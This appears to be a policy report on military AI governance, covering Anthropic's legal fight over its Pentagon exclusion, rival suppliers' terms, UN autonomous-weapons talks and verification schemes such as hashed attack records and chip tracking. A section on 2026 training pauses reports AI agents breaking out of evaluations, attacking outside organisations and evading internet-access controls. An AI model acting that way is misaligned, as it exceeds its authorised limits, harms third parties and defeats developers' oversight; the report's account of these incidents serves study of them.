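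The two courts interpreted the same events differently. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The law firm analysis *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) indicates that the majority counted refusals at one agency as evidence of risk. Judge Lin noted that the researchers had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. According to Judge Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use but nobody had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object.

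The majority has the stronger technical argument about refusals, because an installed model may refuse a soldier's request even if Anthropic can no longer reach it, and testing cannot anticipate every request. But other companies also train their models to refuse some tasks, so this reasoning could justify excluding almost any of them. It does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, except that Anthropic had rejected the contract term.

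Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read Section 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as Section 3252, which would have decided the case for Anthropic. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Her reading fits the law's list of risks, which begins with sabotage and malicious functions, although Congress wrote "any person" in Section 4713 and "an adversary" in Section 3252.

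The rulings conflict on the government's motive but not on the statutes. The refusal probably explains why Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, since there would have been no dispute without it. The public criticism better explains why the punishment was so broad, including the ban on unrelated business, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

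On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors need to remove Claude from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

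### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The contract language OpenAI published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

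The limit in OpenAI's contract depends on the Pentagon's own rules, chiefly Directive 3000.09, which Trump has ordered the department to revise. If the new version requires less human control, the contract will probably prohibit less, without anyone breaking or renegotiating it. Anthropic's restriction would have stayed the same even if the directive changed.

After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in early March stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. This is closer to Anthropic's restriction, although "intentionally" leaves unclear whether the clause protects people whose data an agency collects while looking for someone else. OpenAI also said that it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety filters in place and involve its own security-cleared staff. These controls could reveal or block some misuse, which Anthropic's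 written restrictions could not do. Amodei, whose company had just lost the work to OpenAI, dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater" in an internal memo quoted in Judge Lin's order.

Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems a few days earlier. Google reportedly followed in April with an agreement allowing its AI to be used for any lawful government purpose. According to press accounts, the agreement states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how far the limits bind the department or who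 would notice a breach.

Michael has since described Anthropic's limits more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC on 20 November that the company's terms of service prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record shows the negotiations failed over two narrower restrictions. He may have been describing the terms for ordinary customers, but his description makes the Pentagon's demand look more necessary than the record does.

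### How much competition explains

Hegseth invoked a race in his January strategy when he ordered the "any lawful use" clause, so rivalry helped create the demand. There is much less evidence of rivalry in the punishment. Neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's on 27 February mentioned China or any other rival. Both men complained that a company was trying to dictate to the armed forces, a complaint a government could make without strategic competition. War was also a more immediate pressure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit cited the "active military conflict" under way when it refused in April to suspend the designation.

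Commercial rivalry mattered more directly. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was a credible threat only because those vendors existed, and OpenAI's agreement soon proved him right. The Pentagon could avoid Anthropic's restrictions by buying from a supplier that had made a weaker promise or none. A limit set by one company therefore may have little effect on what the armed forces do, even if it controls how that company's model is used.

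But the Pentagon could not fully replace Anthropic. It used the company's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the administration was defending the designation in May while working out how to adopt Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software weaknesses. A supplier with a unique capability has some bargaining power, but may lose it when a competitor catches up.

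Retaliation for speech could also reduce transparency. Employees of leading AI companies told the California court that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the technology's dangers. If companies conclude that Anthropic's real mistake was to publicise the dispute, they may negotiate their limits in private, and the public will know less about military AI even if the limits survive. Judge Lin thought the record plausibly supported the idea that officials would have quietly made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic.

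Anthropic survived the dispute. It raised $81.3 billion when it joined the stock market in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Refusal still carried a financial risk. The company had estimated that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, though Judge Lin had blocked them since March. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in before any court could help.

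### Promises that companies changed

Three companies weakened earlier promises, and the reasons they gave support the commitment claim to different degrees.

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its tools to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesperson told reporters that there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned work on cyber security with a Pentagon research agency. OpenAI presented the new policy as clearer and did not cite a rival. The old ban was broad enough to rule out harmless or defensive work, so its removal is weak evidence that competition leads companies to break commitments.

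In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped both promises in February 2025. Explaining the change, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. Governments make a similar argument for developing military AI quickly. Google also had a commercial reason, since its competitors were already selling AI to the armed forces. The statement shows that Google considered strategic competition an acceptable reason to give in public, though it was not necessarily the decisive one.

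Anthropic's change concerned AI development, not military use. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, the day its leaders met Hegseth. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy was a comprehensive rewrite, so it is very unlikely to have been a response to that day's meeting.

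Kaplan admitted more clearly than Google did that competition weakened a commitment, but the competitors were other AI companies. Anthropic also changed its promise before having to keep it, so the company never technically broke the promise.

In the same week, Anthropic gave up one form of restraint and accepted heavy losses to keep another. Kaplan's reasoning could have applied to both, since the Pentagon could get other companies' models for the uses that Anthropic refused. But the two restrictions put government and defence business at risk, whereas a long pause could have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers. Competition may lead companies to drop first the promises that would harm them most to keep.

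### The pauses of 2026 and the White House Accord

Companies also stopped some work while their competitors continued. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a cyber security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's models also breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

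OpenAI went further in September, when it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, after an agent in training had evaded controls on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company had also dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

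These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the critics' argument, that competition prevents any company from stopping. But they all followed failures for which the companies were plainly responsible, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or driven customers away. Competition is most likely to reward safety in those circumstances. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to restart. None of the pauses required them to refuse a government that wanted a capability, so they show little about how a supplier would respond to pressure from the Pentagon.

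A company's promises do not always predict its conduct. Anthropic paused some training six months after withdrawing its promise to pause. The promise might still have been useful, because outsiders could have cited it if the company had refused to pause.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that the accord was voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Competitors will evidently accept common standards when the others do too. But each company can still choose its own pace, so Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race.

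The reported terms cover how companies control their own models, but not what the armed forces may do with them. They would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion.

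## What states have agreed to in negotiations

Companies can limit how they supply AI, but only governments can make rules that bind armed forces. Governments have been discussing one part of military AI, autonomous weapons, at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately.

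The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to join, and no inspectors check whether it complies. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single formal objection defeats a proposal. A state can therefore block a protocol that it would be free not to join. It has some reason to do so, because other governments would probably cite the protocol against it even if it did not join.

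A text that passes by consensus is good evidence of what the least willing party will tolerate. When a text is blocked, it is hard to tell which states were unwilling, because once one state has objected, others that agree with it can stay silent. Votes in the UN General Assembly show more about each government's position, but voting either way has few consequences, because a resolution on weapons creates no legal duty for its supporters and a single opponent cannot stop it.

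### The draft text

In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

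In September 2026, the experts reached consensus on a text that sets out possible contents for an instrument but does not settle whether it should be legally binding. That question went to the review conference, which the parties hold every five years. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

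### The review conference of November 2026

Khaama Press reported that before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Campaigners wanted a one-year deadline. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules, while France sought support for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions.

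Russia halted the conference on its first morning, 16 November. It objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session, but no other state supported this, according to the German news agency DPA, cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Without an agenda, delegates had to negotiate informally behind closed doors for much of the week, which made the talks less transparent to the public. On the Thursday, Russia demanded changes to the draft report, including some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

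As the talks ran past their Friday deadline, a compromise draft proposed negotiations towards a "framework protocol". The protocol would mainly have codified the existing laws of war as they apply to autonomous weapons, with room to develop further rules "where appropriate". A diplomat told the news agency AFP that only one delegation was still actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, insisted that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries stood behind Russia. If he was right, the consensus rule let those countries benefit from Russia's objections without defending objections of their own.

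On 21 November, countries at UN talks on "killer robots" agreed that experts would spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

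Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but said the possibility of one was "still open", Anews reports. Campaigners were less pleased. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Stop Killer Robots' complaint of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which funds work on international law, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

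Nakamitsu has a point. The experts, who earlier had to assemble elements, must now produce an instrument. Washington also did not get the five years it wanted or a guarantee that the result would be non-binding. But the campaigners are right that the main weakness remains: any state that objected to binding rules in 2026 can object again in 2028. The fight over legal form may also have drawn attention away from content. A binding protocol that mostly repeated existing law might restrain armed forces less than a non-binding text with precise standards for testing and human control.

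### How the main military powers voted

In October 2026, a month before the conference, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 in favour, a figure the International Committee of the Red Cross also gives. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained.

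The committee had approved its first resolution on the subject in 2023, when United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* listed the opponents and abstainers by name:

| State | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In favour | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | Against |
| India | Against | Not against |
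| Ukraine | In favour or absent | Not against |

The Straits Times names only three of the nine states that abstained in 2026 (China, Iran and Saudi Arabia), so India and Ukraine may have voted in favour, abstained or been absent.

The 2023 resolution asked mainly for a report and the 2026 one called for negotiations, but support hardly changed, from 164 states to 163. However, the United States, China, Russia and Israel, which are among the most advanced in military AI, did not vote for the 2026 resolution.

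The majority is also less united than the total suggests. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The gap is partly because the convention has 128 parties, while the UN has 193 members. Some governments probably also support talks but have not decided whether to accept a treaty.

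The United States was already competing with China when it voted in favour in 2023, so competition alone does not explain why its vote changed. It did not want a treaty then either. In 2021 President Biden's officials had rejected binding rules and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. Under President Trump, the United States began to oppose much milder texts. In 2025 it voted against a resolution to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, which 167 states supported and five opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. It also opposed that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, which Stop Killer Robots (2025) had criticised as too "modest".

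Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a disarmament newsletter, connects the new voting pattern with Trump's re-election. His re-election explains the votes against mild texts better than rivalry does, since informal exchanges would not have reduced US military capability. It does not explain the opposition to a treaty, which began before his second term.

A vote against a resolution also does not always reflect a government's policy. In 2025 the United States, Britain, France and Russia were among nine states that opposed a resolution demanding human control over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. Yet the United States, Britain and France had jointly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use. They may have objected to the resolution's scope. The systems it covered include warning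 sensors, and an armed force might want AI to sort data from those sensors even if it would never let AI order a launch.

### Declarations and dialogues

Governments have agreed more readily to documents that bind nobody:

| Instrument | Who joined | What they agreed to do or disclose | Outside checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | The United States and 57 others by late 2024 | Review, test and oversee military AI; publish "appropriate" information | None | Little public activity since January 2025 |
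| REAIM summits, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | More than 60 states, then 61, then 35 | Follow broad principles; share information on oversight where security allows (2026) | None | Active, with less support |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The United States and China | Keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | None | Not publicly withdrawn |
| US–Chinese AI dialogue, 2026 | The United States and China | Hold talks and use a channel for AI incidents | None | New; next exchange due by November 2026 |

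The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Governments that endorse it agree to test systems throughout their lives, to be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also agree to publish information about how they do this, but each government decides what is "appropriate" to release. The February version included a provision on human control over nuclear decisions, which the final version left out.

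China, Russia and India did not endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, so it shows only what the United States and its partners will accept. The United States also had to change little to follow it, because Defense Department Directive 3000.09 already required much of the same for autonomous weapons. Endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups, but the declaration has received little attention since Trump returned to office.

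The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have had more success in bringing rivals together, at least at first. More than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" at The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the more specific document adopted in Seoul in 2024, which included human control over decisions on nuclear use, but China did not. Two months later, President Xi Jinping accepted a similar principle in his statement with Biden, so China's refusal in Seoul is weak evidence that it opposed the principle itself.

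At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined. The signatories agreed to principles on human responsibility, risk assessment, testing and training. They also agreed to share information about national oversight where that was consistent with national security, an exception that could cover almost anything a government wants to hide. Reuters reported that some delegates blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe for governments' reluctance to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries advance.

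In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest example of a limit shared by the two main competitors. American policy already required it, so Biden conceded nothing, but Xi went further than China previously had in public. The two leaders did not define control or offer evidence of compliance. Their statement also leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning and intelligence systems that would inform a leader's decision.

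Axios and Reuters reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The reported terms do not limit any weapons. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

An incident channel could still keep one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but only if both sides use it in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. Officials might be willing to report an accident with a commercial model through the new channel, but reporting a failed weapon would be much more embarrassing and reveal more to a rival. The two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement.

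### Rivalry and the other reasons for refusal

Brekelmans's remark is direct testimony that rivalry makes governments wary of limits, but a treaty on an older weapon provides stronger evidence. When the parties to the weapons convention could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, the states that wanted a ban wrote their own treaty in 1997, and they did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never been bound by it.

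These withdrawals support the commitment claim, although the five states did not break the treaty, since they used its exit procedure. They feared an invasion more than falling behind in a technology. The withdrawals are also a warning for campaigners who want to move talks on autonomous weapons to another forum. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) urged such a move on the day the Geneva talks ended, and Stop Killer Robots had already suggested the General Assembly, where one state cannot block a text. The willing states could probably finish a treaty sooner there, but the main military powers might stay out, and members that felt threatened by those powers might later leave.

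Rivalry is a weaker reason to reject a protocol when it would bind both sides, unless each side expects the other to cheat or stay out. That fear is reasonable for autonomous weapons, because software is hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. It may explain some of the United States' long-standing opposition to a treaty. But it cannot justify every refusal, since states can discuss definitions or compare their testing rules without inspecting anyone's weapons.

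Opponents of new rules often argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but they do not specify how much testing an autonomous weapon needs or how closely a person must supervise it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but they need not publish the reviews, and the United States, Israel and India have not joined the protocol.

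The compromise draft in Geneva is a rough test of whether this argument was sincere. A government that objected only to new law should have found it fairly easy to accept a protocol that codified existing law. The clause allowing further rules gave sceptics one legitimate reason for concern, but negotiators could have deleted it. Russia's repeated procedural objections suggest that it wanted to slow the process as well as change the text.

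Russia has also been inconsistent about which forum should handle autonomous weapons. In 2023 it told the First Committee that the resolution on autonomous weapons would undermine the experts working under the convention, but three years later it obstructed the convention's own conference. It may have done both because it prefers a forum in which it has a veto. Campaigners suggested another motive, which was to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. A Russian representative complained that the European Union was making "politically motivated statements", so the dispute over observers may have had more to do with the war than with competition in AI.

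Disputed definitions are an obstacle to agreement, but a government can also use them to support a ban that doesn't restrict the weapons it wants. In papers for the talks, China proposed defining an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, strikes indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, and using it would already be illegal. Under that definition, China could support a ban and keep building drones that choose targets but have an off switch. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

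The parties also disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet. DPA cites experts who see no evidence that anyone has used a fully autonomous lethal weapon, while Stop Killer Robots says that armed forces have already tested or deployed autonomous weapons, including in Ukraine. Part of this disagreement is probably about definitions, since a drone that follows a target its operator chose may count as autonomous to some observers but not others.

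LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to allow one. Ukraine seems to have a stronger military reason to refuse than any other state, because it is fighting a larger army and relies heavily on self-guiding drones. A protocol might not restrict it much, since its operators usually choose the target and the rules might permit such drones. Its position still suggests that even a state at war need not reject binding rules.

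## Mechanisms for verification and information sharing

States will want to know whether their rivals are following whatever instrument the experts in Geneva recommend in 2028. Some verification methods reveal almost nothing of military value, but others would let foreign inspectors examine a weapon's software. The more intrusive methods raise the same trade-off between transparency and security that has blocked earlier agreements.

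### Rules, test standards and hotlines

In the least intrusive measures, a government gives its rival information, and the rival decides whether to believe it without a way to verify it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes several such measures from a workshop held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, including hotlines and sharing incident reports and tests. The paper argues that voluntary measures suit a fast-changing technology because a few states can start small and revise the measures as they go, but it acknowledges that states can easily discard them.

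A state could begin by publishing the rules it uses to review weapons, as the United States and Britain already do. A rival learns who must approve a weapon and at what stage, but nothing about how the weapon works. The rival can't tell whether officials follow the rules, since a secret waiver leaves the published text unchanged. Publishing the number of waivers each year, without naming the weapons, would help a little, because outsiders would notice if the number rose from two to forty.

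Exchanging test standards would reveal more. Two armed forces might agree, for example, that a drone must recognise targets in fog and among decoys, and agree on how many trials are enough. Shoker and colleagues think companies can share safety research while keeping performance research private, because the two are separate. Safety and performance are harder to separate in a weapon, because an enemy who learns that a drone was never tested in snow may wait for snow to attack. States could therefore exchange methods, such as how to choose trials and how many failures to tolerate, and keep the exact conditions and the test data secret. NATO members already share test standards for munitions, but they are allies. A rival would have to trust that the other side had run the tests.

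Hotlines help after something has gone wrong. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship, the *Liberty*, and not joining the fighting. A government could explain a runaway drone in the same way. The rival would hear that a system had failed, and perhaps which one, but could not tell from the call alone whether the caller was passing off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents has this weakness unless the two governments also agree on what evidence a caller should provide.

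### An autonomous incidents agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, after years of their ships harassing and sometimes colliding with each other. Captains had to stay clear of the other navy's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Each side gave several days' notice of dangerous exercises, and officers met every year to review incidents. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent agreement for autonomous systems.

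Such an agreement might set minimum distances for uncrewed ships and aircraft, require them to signal that they are uncrewed, and oblige states to report any they lose control of. Each navy would check compliance with its own radar and cameras, so nobody would need to inspect bases or code. A rival might exploit the agreed distances, for instance by herding a drone boat that always turns away at 500 metres.

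Establishing intent is the main difficulty. A crewed ship usually comes too close because its captain chose to, but a drone may do so because of an order, a software fault or jamming. A state could therefore blame a fault for an approach it had ordered. The parties could avoid disputes over intent by holding each state responsible for its vehicles whatever the cause. They could then examine the vehicle's logs at the annual meeting if the owner was willing to share them.

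Two past incidents suggest that the agreement should also cover how crews treat drones. In December 2016 a Chinese naval crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. In March 2023, according to the US military, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and one struck its propeller. Russia denied any contact. The 1972 agreement was still in force, but the Russian pilots may have been bolder because they did not risk killing a crew.

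### Records of human control

Radar and cameras cannot show whether a person chose a drone's target. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed that states keep evidence that a person had controlled each attack, so that this could be checked afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

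Suppose an operator fires a missile from a drone. The control station saves the video on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this file. A device then runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a digest. Gubrud and Altmann call this device a "glass box" because its hardware and software are public. The box stores the digest with the time, and an international treaty organisation collects the digests during periodic inspections.

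Eight months later, another state claims that a machine chose the target. The organisation asks for the file and applies the same function to it. If the result matches the stored digest, the file has not changed since the box recorded it. Changing even one frame of the video would change the result, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same digest. The organisation sees only the record of this attack, and the state keeps the others secret.

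Each digest has a timestamp, so a rival that stole the whole database could count a state's attacks and see when they became more frequent, even though the digests themselves would be, as Gubrud and Altmann say, only "strings of gibberish". The state could hide this by combining each day's digests into one and depositing only that, but the organisation could not then pick attacks at random without asking the state how many there had been.

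A matching digest proves only that the record is unchanged. A state could stage the video or fabricate it before the box computed the digest. Even a genuine video might show an operator pressing a button two seconds after a machine suggested a target, which is minimal human control. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on a machine's assessment. This requirement is much stricter than current American policy, and video of an operator's hands could not show that it was met.

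The digests also do not prove that the state recorded every attack. A drone flown from an unregistered control station would leave no digest. Gubrud and Altmann therefore want another glass box on the weapon, which would detect the launch and store the digest sent from the control station. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, the recorded times would show it. This would not help with a weapon that the state never registered. To detect one, outsiders would have to notice an attack, work out who was responsible and find that no digest matched it.

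*Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) suggests that the verifying organisation investigate some attacks chosen at random and others that look suspicious, for example because reactions seem too fast for a person or a swarm splits into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. The state would hand over its records months later, when they no longer mattered to the fighting. If 1 per cent of its recorded attacks broke the rules, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, though the organisation would still have to recognise a false record.

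Armed forces routinely record remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the proposal to add negligible cost. But in 2024 he was still calling for simulations, hardware trials and a systematic study of cheating, so it remains a design. It also covers only uncrewed weapons. If software suggested a person to attack, as Israeli officers say Lavender did, and a crewed aircraft dropped the bomb, the scheme would produce no record.

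### Inspection by sampling

Inspectors who cannot examine every weapon can check a random sample. Suppose a state declares 1,000 drones and has put forbidden software on 20 of them, and inspectors check 50. The chance that all 50 are compliant is the product of 50 fractions, starting with 980/1,000 and 979/999. This is about 35.5 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 64.5 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. They would need to check 138 drones to reach 95 per cent. If the state had altered only two drones, checking 50 would give them less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation.

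The United States and Russia used a form of sampling under New START, a treaty that limited their long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base the inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. No inspections took place after March 2020.

That method works for warheads because removing them takes time and equipment. The 64.5 per cent figure holds only if the forbidden software is still on the drones when the inspectors arrive. If the hosts have a day's notice and can reload a drone in minutes, the chance of finding a violation falls almost to zero, however large the sample. Altmann adds that a state could pass an inspection and upload an autonomous version soon afterwards. It could also keep the altered drones out of the declared 1,000.

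Armed forces would almost certainly refuse to let foreigners read their code. Inspectors could instead compare a cryptographic digest of the software on each sampled drone with the digest of an approved version. A match would show that the drone ran the approved software, but someone would first have to establish that the approved version contained no autonomous mode.

A seal on a drone's data port might show that someone had changed the software between inspections. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on seals, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, mentions more than 23,000 of them at nuclear facilities. Seals would suit drones in storage, but an army at war may need to update its drones every week, which would break the seals each time.

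### Monitoring large computing facilities

Inspectors could verify compliance with an agreement on AI development by monitoring the chips used to train models, because the largest models need many thousands of specialised chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that very few companies can make these chips. Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the memory. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

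Existing chips are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. In a separate search limited to large sites, Epoch located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

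Inspectors can check the location of a known chip without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as non-invasive, unlike visits by inspectors, but less established. The owner of a smuggled chip cannot make it seem closer than it is unless somebody extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and moves that key closer to the server.

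How easily an undeclared site can be found depends mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all those below it. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state tries to hide it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out work in secret data centres.

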